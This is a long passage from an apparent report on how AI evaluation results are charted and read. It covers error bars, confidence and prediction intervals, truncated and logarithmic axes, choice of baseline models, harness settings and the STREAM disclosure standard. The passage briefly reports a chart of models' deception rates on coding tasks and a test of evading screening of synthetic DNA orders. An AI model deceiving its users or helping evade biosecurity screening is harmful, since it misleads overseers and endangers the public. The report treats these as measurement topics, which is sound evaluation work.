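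Error bars that show a confidence interval or standard error shrink as the number of runs grows, but the standard deviation settles at a fixed value. If Model B had been run 20,000 times with the same proportion of each rating, its confidence interval would narrow from ±0.37 to ±0.04, even though 2,500 responses would be rated 9.

Error bars look the same whichever measure of uncertainty they show, so readers depend on the label. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, 5% had no explanation and only one showed a 95% confidence interval. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that AI developers who draw error bars mostly use one standard error each way, often without saying so. Such a bar contains the true value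 only about 68% of the time and is about half as long as a 95% interval.

### When two bars overlap

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap, but how well this works depends on the kind of error bar. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the usual formula gives these results.

| Position of the bars | P value for the difference |
|---|---|
| Standard-error bars just touch | 0.16 |
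| 95% confidence intervals overlap by 29% of their length | 0.05 |
| 95% confidence intervals just touch | 0.006 |

A gap between two scores' confidence intervals is strong evidence that the scores differ, but a small gap between their standard-error bars is not. Confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Sarah Belia and colleagues tested whether researchers can interpret error bars. They invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine journals to adjust a figure on a website until two means with error bars looked just significantly different (P < 0.05). The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions. They didn't adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard errors, or appreciate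 that the correct placement depends on whether the two means are independent. In a similar study that Hofman and colleagues describe, researchers and graduate students judged a list of false statements about confidence intervals and, on average, endorsed more than half.

The point about independence matters for AI evaluations because two models usually attempt the same items. In the last section's example, the intervals for Models X and Y (64% to 76% and 69% to 81%) overlap heavily, yet the paired analysis gave an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points for Y's 5-point lead. A reader can't see the pairing in two separate bars.

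The remedy is to plot the difference itself, with a dot at 5 points, a line from 0.7 to 9.3, and a reference line at zero. Cumming and Finch (2005), in *Inference by Eye*, give this as a general rule for reading figures: "Seek bars that relate directly to effects of interest". Reviewers can then read the answer to their question from the chart without any rule about overlap. Because 20 models form 190 pairs, the chart needs a fixed point of comparison, and the obvious choice is the developer's previous model. The case for this plot rests more on logic than on experiments, and Hofman and colleagues list it among the displays that still need testing.

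### Bars on top of bars

Many model reports draw a solid column up to the score and put the error bar at its top. The column creates what Newman and Scholl (2012) called the within-the-bar bias. According to Arawjo, people see the column as a container, so values inside it seem more likely than values outside. If a column ends at 70%, a true rate of 67% would seem more plausible than one of 73%, although both are equally far from the estimate. On a chart of dangerous behaviour, this would lead reviewers to expect the true rate to be lower than the measured one. Plotting the score as a dot avoids the bias, which is why Hofman and colleagues used dots in their experiments.

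Error bars cause a further problem on dots as well as columns. Because the bars have sharp ends, readers tend to treat every value inside them as possible and every value outside as ruled out. Correll and Gleicher (2014) criticized error bars on both counts in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*. According to Arawjo's account of their work, this all-or-nothing reading also leads people to overestimate the difference between two groups.

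### Certainty about a mean

Hofman and colleagues studied a different mistake, treating certainty about an average as certainty about a single outcome. They invented a game in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". A player could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, versus 100 metres for the standard one. The standard deviation of individual slides was about 15 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

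Participants in the first experiment saw one of two charts based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. One chart had 95% confidence intervals for the means, which were less than 2 metres long and clearly apart. The other had 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides. These overlapped almost completely. After the researchers excluded people who failed a simple check, 1,743 remained.

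People who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. They were also willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars for it, while the prediction-interval group would pay 50. Its expected benefit was only 17.50. A fuller caption that described both kinds of interval narrowed the gap to 72 against 54.

The second experiment, with 1,830 people after exclusions, added two displays. One kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the range of individual slides. The other was an animation in which each frame showed one random slide of each boulder. Participants then placed 100 balls on a scale to show where they expected slides to land, which let the researchers calculate how much variation participants imagined.

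| Display | Average price offered | Standard deviation that participants imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 | About 11 metres |
| Confidence intervals, stretched axis | 70 | About 11 metres |
| Prediction intervals | 52 | About 17.5 metres |
| Animation | 49 | About 17.5 metres |
| Correct value | 17.50 | 15.3 metres |

Confidence intervals also made people less sensitive to how good the special boulder was. When the researchers raised its average to 116 metres, its true chance of winning rose from 57% to 76%. Estimates rose by 10 points among people who saw prediction intervals or the animation, but by only 3 points among people who saw confidence intervals. Many in the confidence interval group had already answered close to 100%.

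The participants were members of the public, recruited online, and might have had little experience with error bars. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Each person saw a scientific finding with the uncertainty of the estimate, the variation between individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the estimate could significantly overestimate the effect, despite their training. Showing both made their perceptions more accurate and, on average, didn't seem to change their other impressions of the findings. Of all the participants in these experiments, the data scientists are probably the most similar to AI safety reviewers.

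With AI evaluations, it is easy to mistake near-certainty that one model is worse for a large difference between the models' individual responses. *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), a blog post about Zhang and colleagues' work, warns that intuitions from a familiar setting fail when samples are much larger or measurements are coarser. An evaluation with thousands of runs and a pass-or-fail score has both features. Suppose an old model responds dangerously in 4% of 10,000 runs and a new one in 5%. The confidence intervals (3.6% to 4.4% and 4.6% to 5.4%) don't overlap, so the new model is almost certainly worse. But if we pick one response from each model at random, the new model's is more dangerous 4.8% of the time, the old model's is more dangerous 3.8% of the time, and they tie the other 91.4% of the time.

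The difference still matters to a developer who serves every request, because over a million similar requests the new model would give 10,000 more dangerous responses. Hofman and colleagues asked about single outcomes, which confidence intervals aren't meant to describe, and they note that replacing these intervals everywhere would lose useful information. For Model B, a chart could serve both purposes with one bar per rating and a small marker for the mean and its interval.

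### Gradients and violins

Correll and Gleicher proposed replacing the sharp-ended bar with a gradient plot, which is solid across the 95% interval and fades out beyond it. A violin plot of the estimate narrows towards the less plausible values. According to Arawjo, people in a series of experiments drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots than from error bars, and violin plots worked as well as gradient plots.

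Correll and Gleicher calculated the fade from a formula that assumes bell-shaped data. Arawjo thinks this assumption is generally unsafe for AI evaluations, so he proposes a "smudge plot" that doesn't need it. The evaluator calculates 99% and 99.9% intervals by the same method as the 95% one, and the colour fades to 20% opacity at the 99% limit and 2% at the 99.9% limit. Model B's mean would have a solid block from 1.63 to 2.37, fading out at about 1.4 and 2.6. He doesn't report testing this version with readers.

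A violin can also confuse readers because the same shape often shows the distribution of scores, not the uncertainty of their mean. A violin of Model B's ratings would bulge at 1 and 9, while a violin of its estimated mean would be a small lump at 2.0. A gradient or violin that shows only the uncertainty of the mean doesn't help readers see the 9s.

### Dots and animations

A quantile dotplot shows probability as dots that a reader can count. Suppose a model responds dangerously in 3 of 500 runs, and the developer's policy sets a limit of 1%. The evaluator uses that result to calculate how probable each possible true rate is, then divides the range of rates into 20 slices of equal probability and draws one dot for each, so every dot represents a 5% chance. Five of the 20 dots lie above 1%, so there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the true rate is over the limit.

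Kay and colleagues (2016) developed displays like this for predictions of when a bus will arrive. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) then tested dotplots against intervals, density curves, cumulative plots, short texts and a display with no uncertainty. Participants made 40 decisions about when to go to the bus stop, with a payoff that depended on how long they waited and whether they missed the bus. The researchers concluded that dotplots with 50 dots and cumulative plots worked best.

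Animations like the one in the boulder game also let readers count outcomes. In an earlier experiment that Hofman and colleagues cite, people estimated how often one group would beat another, and they were more accurate with animations than with error bars or violin plots. In the boulder game, however, animations did no better than prediction intervals. Hofman and colleagues suspect that the order of their questions explains this. Participants first said that the standard boulder would win half the time, which may have kept most of them from guessing that the better boulder would usually lose.

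Animation is a bad choice for showing rare behaviour. The boulder animation ran at 2.5 frames a second. At that speed, something a model does once in a thousand runs would appear about once every seven minutes.

### How much could a better display help?

An experiment can show that one display beat another without showing how much either improved decisions. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measures that improvement using a hypothetical, perfectly rational participant in the same experiment. It calculates the best average payoff this participant could get without seeing the display (the baseline) and after seeing it (the benchmark). The difference is the value of the information, and real participants' results can be placed on that scale.

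The example decision is whether to salt a car park before a cold night. The penalty is 10 points for salting when it doesn't freeze and 100 for failing to salt when it does. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, so the chance of freezing varies from 0.6% to 15.9%.

| Participant | Average loss per night |
|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast and never salts | 7.96 |
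| Makes perfect use of a display of the average only | 7.96 |
| Makes perfect use of a display that includes the uncertainty | 5.69 |

A display of the average alone is worthless here, no matter how well somebody designs it.

Wu and colleagues then applied the method to two award-winning experiments. In the bus study, Fernandes and colleagues had reported that with 50 dots, half of decisions would earn over 95% of the best possible payoff and about 80% would earn over 90%. But someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have averaged 92%, 90% or 96% of the best payoff, depending on the payoff scheme. Reading the displays perfectly was worth between 4 and 28 cents over 40 decisions, which gave participants little reason to try.

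The ranking also changed when Wu and colleagues estimated average payoffs over every trial instead of only the last one. The short texts came first under all three payoff schemes, and the 50-dot plot came fourth, fourth and eighth. Wu and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original payoffs exactly, so their ranking isn't certain, but the evidence for dotplots is clearly weaker than the original conclusion suggests.

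Their analysis also separates two reasons for a poor decision. People may fail to get the information from the display, or they may get it and then choose badly. Most displays in the bus study conveyed well over half of the useful information, and much of the loss came from poor choices people made after getting it. People who saw plain intervals had the most trouble using what they had learned to make a good decision.

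In the other experiment, Kale and colleagues (2021) asked people to decide whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports team. Participants saw dotplots, animations, intervals or density curves. Their decisions were close to the best possible with all four, but they were much worse at estimating how often the team would score higher with the new player. Dotplots conveyed the most information for that estimate and animations the least, perhaps because people didn't watch them for long enough. Developers who test a new chart by asking reviewers to read probabilities from it may therefore misjudge how well reviewers would make decisions with it.

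By this standard, the experiment by Elting and colleagues had no room for improvement, because a doctor who always stopped the trial would have been right every time. A developer can run the same check on its own reviews. If most models score far below or far above the limit, reviewers can tell them apart even on a crude chart, and drawing the uncertainty in more detail can change few decisions. It can matter much more when scores fall close to the limit.

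### The case for plain confidence intervals

Despite these findings, the 95% confidence interval has advantages. Most technical readers have seen one, and a chart can fit 20 of them side by side. Intervals from different evaluations are also comparable if they all use the same confidence level, but gradients with different fades are not, nor are dotplots with different numbers of dots. An evaluator can check by simulation whether a method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Cumming and Finch welcomed the wider use of confidence intervals in psychology but warned that psychologists may not understand them well. Arawjo, who prefers gradients, thinks reporting confidence intervals is as much as one can ask of developers at present.

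The experiments give good reasons not to rely on intervals alone, because readers misjudge overlap, treat the ends as sharp cutoffs and underestimate how much individual results vary. Readers can also mistake an interval that includes zero for proof that two models are the same. Without the item-level results, the interval for Model Y's lead over Model X ran from −3.7 to 13.7 points, which is compatible with no difference but also with a very large one. If the score measured success at hacking, it would be dangerous to read that interval as "no change".

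A dot with a labelled 95% interval, and the scores shown nearby, is still a reasonable default for comparing averages. Dotplots and animations haven't outperformed it consistently enough to justify asking every reader to learn a new format. Threshold decisions are different, because the ends of an interval don't give the number the reviewer needs.

### The probability of being past the threshold

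In the example of 3 dangerous responses in 500 runs, the observed rate is 0.6% and the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 1.7%. The policy's 1% limit is inside that interval, so the true rate might be on either side of the limit. A reviewer can't tell from the interval how likely each side is.

The 95% in a 95% interval describes how often the method captures the true rate over many repeated samples. Psychonomic Society's *The 95% Stepford Interval* explains that it is a natural fallacy to read it as the chance that one particular interval contains the true rate. Arawjo considers the distinction largely irrelevant in practice, since the two readings usually give nearly the same numbers in large data sets. That is less reassuring for rare behaviour, where even 500 runs may produce only three cases.

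The evaluator needs a Bayesian calculation to get the probability that the true rate is past the threshold, and the answer can depend heavily on which rates the evaluator treats as plausible before the test.

| Assumption before the test | Probability that the true rate is over 1% |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 26% |
| Rates near 0% and 100% are likelier (the Jeffreys prior, a common default) | 19% |
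| The previous model's 500 runs, none of them dangerous, count as if they were the new model's | 1% |

Whether 26% is too high depends on what each mistake would cost. If releasing a model that is over the limit costs L, and delaying one that is under it costs C, then delay is the better choice when the probability is higher than

C / (L + C)

The cut-off is 10/110, or about 9%, with the costs of 100 and 10 from the car park example. (Wu and colleagues put it at 10%, which leads to the same decisions in their example.) A committee with those costs should delay the release under either of the first two assumptions and go ahead under the third. The third assumption therefore needs a strong defence, because it presumes that the new model is no different from the old one, which the evaluation was supposed to test.

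The calculation also relies on the usual assumptions about the runs, the judge and the test requests, which a developer could state in a caption: "26% probability that the true rate is over 1%, if all rates were equally likely beforehand, runs are independent and the judge's scores are correct. Applies only to requests like those tested." The starting assumption matters less with more runs. With 30 dangerous responses in 5,000 runs, the observed rate is still 0.6%, but the probability of being over the limit is well below 1% under either of the first two starting assumptions.

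## How do axes and comparisons change the reading?

A chart can mislead even when its bars are labelled with the correct scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its livestream included a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. PC Gamer lists the scores as 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for the earlier model o3, and 30.8% for GPT-4o. The bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, so GPT-5 looked far ahead of both, although it led o3 by only 5.8 points. FlowingData, a site about data visualization, points out that a bar labelled 52.8% was also taller than the one labelled 69.1%.

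Another chart in the livestream showed how often the models were deceptive about coding tasks. GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0% but was shorter than o3's, which was labelled 47.4%. OpenAI's corrected launch post gives GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that one slide had accurate numbers and wrong bars, while another had wrong numbers.

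To get the right answer, viewers had to rely on the labels in the coding chart and the bars in the deception chart. They could spot the errors only because each chart showed both bars and labels. When Willison wrote about the SWE-bench website in early 2026, its bars had no percentages, so a reader would have had little chance of noticing a misdrawn bar. Plotting software that draws the bars and labels from the same results file prevents this kind of mismatch.

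### Axes that don't start at zero

A chart can mislead even when every bar matches its label. Here are the bars for two models that score 80% and 84%, drawn on axes that start at different values.

| Axis starts at | Height of the bar for 80% | Height of the bar for 84% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 84 | 1 to 1.05 |
| 60 | 20 | 24 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 78 | 2 | 6 | 1 to 3 |

Edward Tufte, who writes about statistical graphics, measures this exaggeration with a "lie factor", the size of an effect in the drawing divided by its size in the data. When the axis starts at 78, the second bar is 200% taller for a score that is 5% higher, so the lie factor is 40.

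*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reviews the dispute over starting a chart's y-axis above zero. A bar shows a value by its length, and cutting off the bottom means the length no longer matches the value, so many guidelines are stricter about bars than about lines. However, the researchers found that truncation also makes differences look larger in other designs, including ones meant to warn readers that the axis has been cut. A zigzag mark or a note at the foot of the axis is therefore not a reliable remedy.

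Truncating the axis still makes sense for some charts. A body temperature of 40°C is only 8% higher than one of 37°C, so a chart starting at zero would make a dangerous fever look trivial. Correll and colleagues note that readers sometimes consider it deceptive *not* to truncate the axis of a chart meant to show a trend. The range of the axis should depend on how large a difference would matter to the decision. A developer can choose that range before it has the results and keep it the same across releases.

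The EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) lists truncated axes and missing error bars among the common faults of AI charts. Adding error bars can reveal that a truncated axis is too narrow. If the scores of 80% and 84% came from 200 items each, the 95% interval for the lower score would begin at about 74%, below the bottom of an axis that starts at 78%. When there is a good reason to truncate, dots are better than bars because their meaning doesn't depend on length.

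### Scores near 100%

If a model's share of safe responses rises from 98% to 99%, its failures have halved. On a chart 500 pixels high with an axis from 0 to 100%, that rise is 5 pixels. A rise from 50% to 51% is also 5 pixels, though it removes only one failure in 50.

Charting failure rates instead of success rates solves most of this problem. Bars for 2% and 1% can start at zero and fill the chart, with one twice as tall as the other. The chart should also show the absolute figures, as text should when it reports rates.

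Some evaluations produce scores near both 0% and 100%. A logit axis stretches both ends of the scale by placing each rate p at log[p / (1 − p)], the logarithm of its odds. The step from 98% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 67%. Few readers outside statistics will know this scale, and it cannot show a score of exactly 0% or 100%. It is therefore better for analysts than for a committee.

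When scores get close to the limit, evaluators often write a harder test. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says it introduced its "Production Benchmarks" because models were close to the maximum on its earlier safety tests. It built the new tests around cases that existing models handled badly, and it warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary use. A chart shouldn't connect scores from the old test to scores from the new one with a line, just as it shouldn't connect scores from different versions of an index.

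### Logarithmic axes

Equal distances represent equal differences on a linear axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic one, so on a logarithmic axis 0.1% is as far from 1% as 1% is from 10%. A logarithmic axis helps when failure rates differ by factors of ten or more. The heights below are for a chart 500 pixels tall, with either a linear axis from 0 to 10% or a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 10%.

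| Failure rate | Height on the linear axis | Height on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 pixels | 500 pixels |
| 1% | 50 pixels | 375 pixels |
| 0.1% | 5 pixels | 250 pixels |
| 0.01% | Half a pixel | 125 pixels |

The logarithmic axis makes all four rates visible but gives a poor impression of total harm. Cutting a failure rate from 10% to 1% looks the same size as cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the first prevents 90,000 failures in a million requests and the second prevents 900. A reviewer who cares about the number of people affected should also see the rates on a linear axis or as counts per million requests.

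A logarithmic axis can't show zero. If a model had no failures in 200 independent runs, the chart could show the upper limit of 1.5% with an arrow pointing down. Bars are a bad choice because a logarithmic axis has no natural starting point. For rates of 0.1% and 1%, the second bar is twice as long as the first if the axis starts at 0.01%, and 1.5 times as long if it starts at 0.001%, although the second rate is ten times the first.

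A logarithmic axis shows a constant rate of growth as a straight line. If a capability starts at 1 hour on a measure such as METR's time horizon and doubles every four months, it reaches 8 hours after one year and 64 after two. On a linear axis, the first year's growth takes up only about a ninth of the chart's height, so a reader might think that little happened until recently. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 64 hours, each year's growth takes up half the height.

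The logarithmic axis also shows a slowdown more clearly. If the doubling time rose to eight months after the first year, the capability would reach about 23 hours instead of 64. A linear chart would still show a bigger rise in the second year (15 hours) than in the first (7 hours), which looks like acceleration. The slope on the logarithmic chart would halve.

A logarithmic axis makes uncertainty at the top look smaller. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 to 66 hours, would cover 61% of a linear axis that ends at 100 hours, but only 30% of a logarithmic axis from one minute to 100 hours. Readers may also be tempted to extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the axis gives no reason to expect the growth to continue.

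Chart makers should name the scale in the axis label. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* labels one axis "Cost per Task (USD, Log Scale)".

### Which way is up?

Safety reports often mix measures that should be high with measures that should be low. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate beside an over-refusal rate (how often the model turns down harmless requests). A reader who glances at the two has to remember that higher is better for the first and lower is better for the second.

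Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial measures both patients' abilities and their symptoms. Brundage, Blackford and colleagues (2017), in *Presenting comparative study PRO results to clinicians and researchers*, tested three solutions on 233 clinicians who treated cancer patients and 248 researchers who studied patients' own reports of their health. Participants saw line graphs of two abilities and two symptoms from an imaginary trial of two treatments.

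The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions. In the "more" version, a higher line meant more of whatever the graph measured, so a rising line meant better physical function but worse pain. In the "better" version, a higher line always meant patients were doing better. The "normed" version adjusted the scores so the average for the general population was 50.

Among clinicians, 68% answered both of the first two questions correctly with the "better" version, compared with 62% for "more" and 61% for "normed". The figures for researchers were 68%, 64% and 54%. Participants chose the wrong treatment significantly more often with the normed graphs than with either of the others, but the difference between "better" and "more" was not statistically significant.

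The separate questions are more informative than the totals. These figures combine clinicians and researchers, and count blank answers as not correct.

| Version | Physical function: correct | Pain: correct | Pain: chose the wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 79% | 79% | 8% |
| More | 82% | 70% | 14% |
| Normed | 83% | 61% | 23% |

People did about equally well with the "better" and "more" versions on physical function, where higher scores were good in both. They did worse with the "more" version on pain, where one would expect a change of direction to cause trouble. However, chance could explain the gap in wrong choices, and the participants were volunteers who received the survey through contacts.

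Participants complained about both versions. Some who saw the "more" graphs were confused that a rising line was good on one graph and bad on the next. Some who saw the "better" graphs found it unnatural that severe fatigue was at the bottom of the scale. When up always means better, the direction is consistent, but a label like "pain" is misleading because the line rises as pain falls.

A safety report can avoid this by changing the metric instead of flipping the axis. Subtracting Anthropic's harmless response rate from 100% gives an unsafe response rate. This and the over-refusal rate both measure failures, so up means worse on both charts. Each metric's name then matches its direction, and results above a line drawn at the policy's limit are unacceptable. Brundage and colleagues tested only a consistent "up is better", so the opposite convention is a reasonable guess that somebody should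 test with safety reviewers. In the meantime, a label such as "lower is better" beside each axis takes little effort to add.

The normed version's poor result is also a reason to be wary of charts that set an earlier model or a human expert at 100 and scale everything else to that. One researcher in the survey complained that, without anchors on the axis, it was hard to tell whether a difference was meaningful.

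### Which older model?

The earlier models included in a chart can determine whether a new model looks safer or more dangerous. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the model's scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. A chart comparing it with only one of them would show an improvement or a decline, depending on which one was used.

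Developers choose different comparisons for different readers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, written for customers, says that the model more than doubles the performance of Opus 4.8 on Frontier-Bench, a set of software engineering tasks. This helps customers decide whether to upgrade from the predecessor, which has the same price. The system card stresses that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. That comparison helps reviewers judge whether the release gives anyone a new dangerous capability.

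A new model that is not more capable overall can still score higher on a specific dangerous capability. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, its most capable model. But Opus 4.8 had scored higher on two tests related to chemical and biological threats, one of which measured whether a model could evade the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A chart for reviewers should compare the new model with the best earlier result on each dangerous capability, even if those results come from different models.

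Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual rise in unsafe responses. With 5,000 independent runs per model, an increase from 1.0% to 1.2% could easily be due to chance. Four more increases of the same size would double the original rate, though no single step would look alarming. Including the same reference model on every chart would reveal the cumulative increase.

A baseline's scores can change even when the baseline is always the same model, because that model may be updated after launch. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports figures for the latest versions of older models, and notes that these may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. This is a fair way to compare the new model with the one users would be switching from. But a reviewer who wants to know whether safety has improved since the last approval needs the figures for the version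 approved then.

Scores being compared should also come from the same test items. In April 2026, the makers of the BridgeBench benchmark claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 had deteriorated within a week. BeInCrypto reports that the model's accuracy on a hallucination test fell from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to BlockPort's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* (2026), the two runs used different sets of tasks, and the model scored similarly on the tasks they shared. A chart with two bars labelled only "last week" and "this week" would have looked like strong evidence of a decline.

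### Which settings?

A model's name on a bar identifies only part of what the evaluator tested. The score can also depend on the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes its actions to the test. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

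Astra's 62.7%, from the standard harness, is the right score for comparing it with other models, because ARC Prize treats that harness as its like-for-like measure. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability, a reviewer would also need the 99.9%. But a chart that put the 99.9% beside another model's standard result would make a gain from the software around Astra look like a gain from the model itself.

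The bars also reflect different reasoning settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at the "high" setting, the only one ARC Prize had time to test. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* compares this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol at its "max" setting. The difference in settings probably doesn't matter here, because the gap in scores is so large and the Opus 5 run cost less ($20,700 against $25,100).

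The highest setting does not always give the highest score. Buntz (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* that Opus 5 did worse on FrontierCode, a coding test, above the "high" setting because it made edits nobody had asked for. An evaluator who tested only "max" would have underestimated the model.

Depending on the settings, a single "model" on a chart can be one agent or several working in parallel. OpenAI published charts that compare GPT-5.6 running as one agent with GPT-5.6 running as four, and on two of the three tests also as 16.

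The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which switching only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5's lead over o3 in the launch chart was 5.8 points, so changing the scaffold could shift a score by more than the gap between two generations of model.

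| What changed | Test | Effect on the same model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points (GPT-5) or 15 (Kimi K2 Thinking) |
| Prompt and temperature settings | GPQA Diamond | Between 74% and 80% |
| Company hosting the model (GLM-4.6) | GPQA Diamond | From about 80% to below 40% |

The last row mostly reflects faults, such as cut-off responses and settings that the hosting company failed to pass on. Epoch found that these faults tended to affect new models more than established ones, and most people want a score in the days after a release.

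Safeguards can change which model answers a prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8, so independent testers couldn't fully evaluate it. A bar labelled "Fable 5" might partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers. This may be the right measurement for users, since they get the same substitution, but it is much weaker evidence of what Fable 5 could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

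Missing runs can also affect a comparison. OpenAI's evaluation of o3 covered only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. If o3's 69.1% came from those 477, counting the 23 missing problems as failures would lower it to 65.9%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 70.5%. That 4.6-point range is nearly as wide as GPT-5's lead.

Using the same settings for every model makes a comparison fair in one sense. Willison notes that a SWE-bench leaderboard used the same prompt for all models, which leaves out the quality of each developer's own harness. A reviewer usually needs two charts, one with the same settings for all models to show which model has changed, and one with each model's strongest known settings to show how dangerous it could be. Anthropic's launch post for Opus 5 names the harness, the number of attempts per task and the fallback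 model for its Frontier-Bench chart in a footnote. A chart for reviewers should put these details beside the bars.

Sometimes a chart's test settings and axis change together. Schmalbach's *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* describes a launch chart that plotted Claude Sonnet 5's results on BrowseComp, a web research test, against cost. Sonnet 5 trailed Opus 4.8. Anthropic later replaced the chart, explaining that the original had used a simpler method than its standard one and had underestimated the model. The new chart allowed up to 10 million tokens per task, and its cost axis ran to about $50 instead of about $10. On this chart, Sonnet 5 appeared able to approach Opus 4.8 if the user spent enough.

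Schmalbach, a software developer, accepts that the new method may be better, but he objects that readers had to compare screenshots to see what had changed. He wanted Anthropic to publish both charts with their data and the exact differences in method. Anthropic had come closer to this when it replaced a chart in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card in November 2025. It added a dated changelog entry explaining that the old chart had shown scores on ARC-AGI-1's public test set and the new one showed scores on the semi-private set.

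## What do developers' reports show, and what do standards ask?

A changelog helps readers follow corrections to a chart, but they also need enough information to judge the chart itself. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for what a model report should disclose about its chemical and biological evaluations. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

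STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Only information in the report itself counts, so if a benchmark's original paper gives scores for human experts and the developer doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit for them. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it gives readers enough detail to see what is wrong with the test.

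### The criteria that affect displays

Five subjects in STREAM largely determine what a reviewer sees.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | The most suitable figures, such as the mean and maximum | A reason for choosing them |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level, or another measure such as the standard error | The number of runs |
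| Example item | One question or task with a sample answer | Whether the example is typical of the test |
| Human baseline | Who took the test, how they scored, and what time and resources they had | How the evaluator recruited and motivated them, and the uncertainty of their scores |
| Ruling a capability in or out | Whether a score could be strong evidence either way | The scores that would count, and whether the evaluator chose them before the test |

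McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative statistics in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than a good average. They encourage developers to plot the full distribution but don't require it. The maximum alone wouldn't show whether Model B, from the earlier example, had scored 9 once or 25 times. "Maximum" is also ambiguous, since in STREAM's sample text the maximum of 68.8% is the score for the best complete run of the test, not the worst single response.

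STREAM's sample text for uncertainty gives a mean of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The runs' scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and 1.96 × 8.2 / √10 is 5.1, close to the interval's margin of 5.2 points, so the interval seems to reflect only the variation between runs. In NIST's terms, it describes benchmark accuracy. For a test with 48 questions, as in another STREAM example, the margin for generalized accuracy would be about 9 points if per-question success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Either interval would satisfy STREAM, so a developer should specify which one it reports.

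Under the criterion on ruling capabilities in or out, developers should explain what a score means before readers interpret it. In the sample text, human novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The imaginary developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has the skill. A chart with a line at 60% would need a label explaining this, or readers might mistake the line for a danger threshold.

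A developer can leave out the human baseline if it explains why and offers another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with other models can lead to "ratcheting", in which each new model looks acceptable next to the previous one even as models become more capable.

Under STREAM, a developer can get full credit for its statistics by reporting them in the text, in a table or in any kind of clearly labelled graph. The experiments in earlier sections suggest that these formats would not all lead to the same decisions.

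### Three reports from spring 2025

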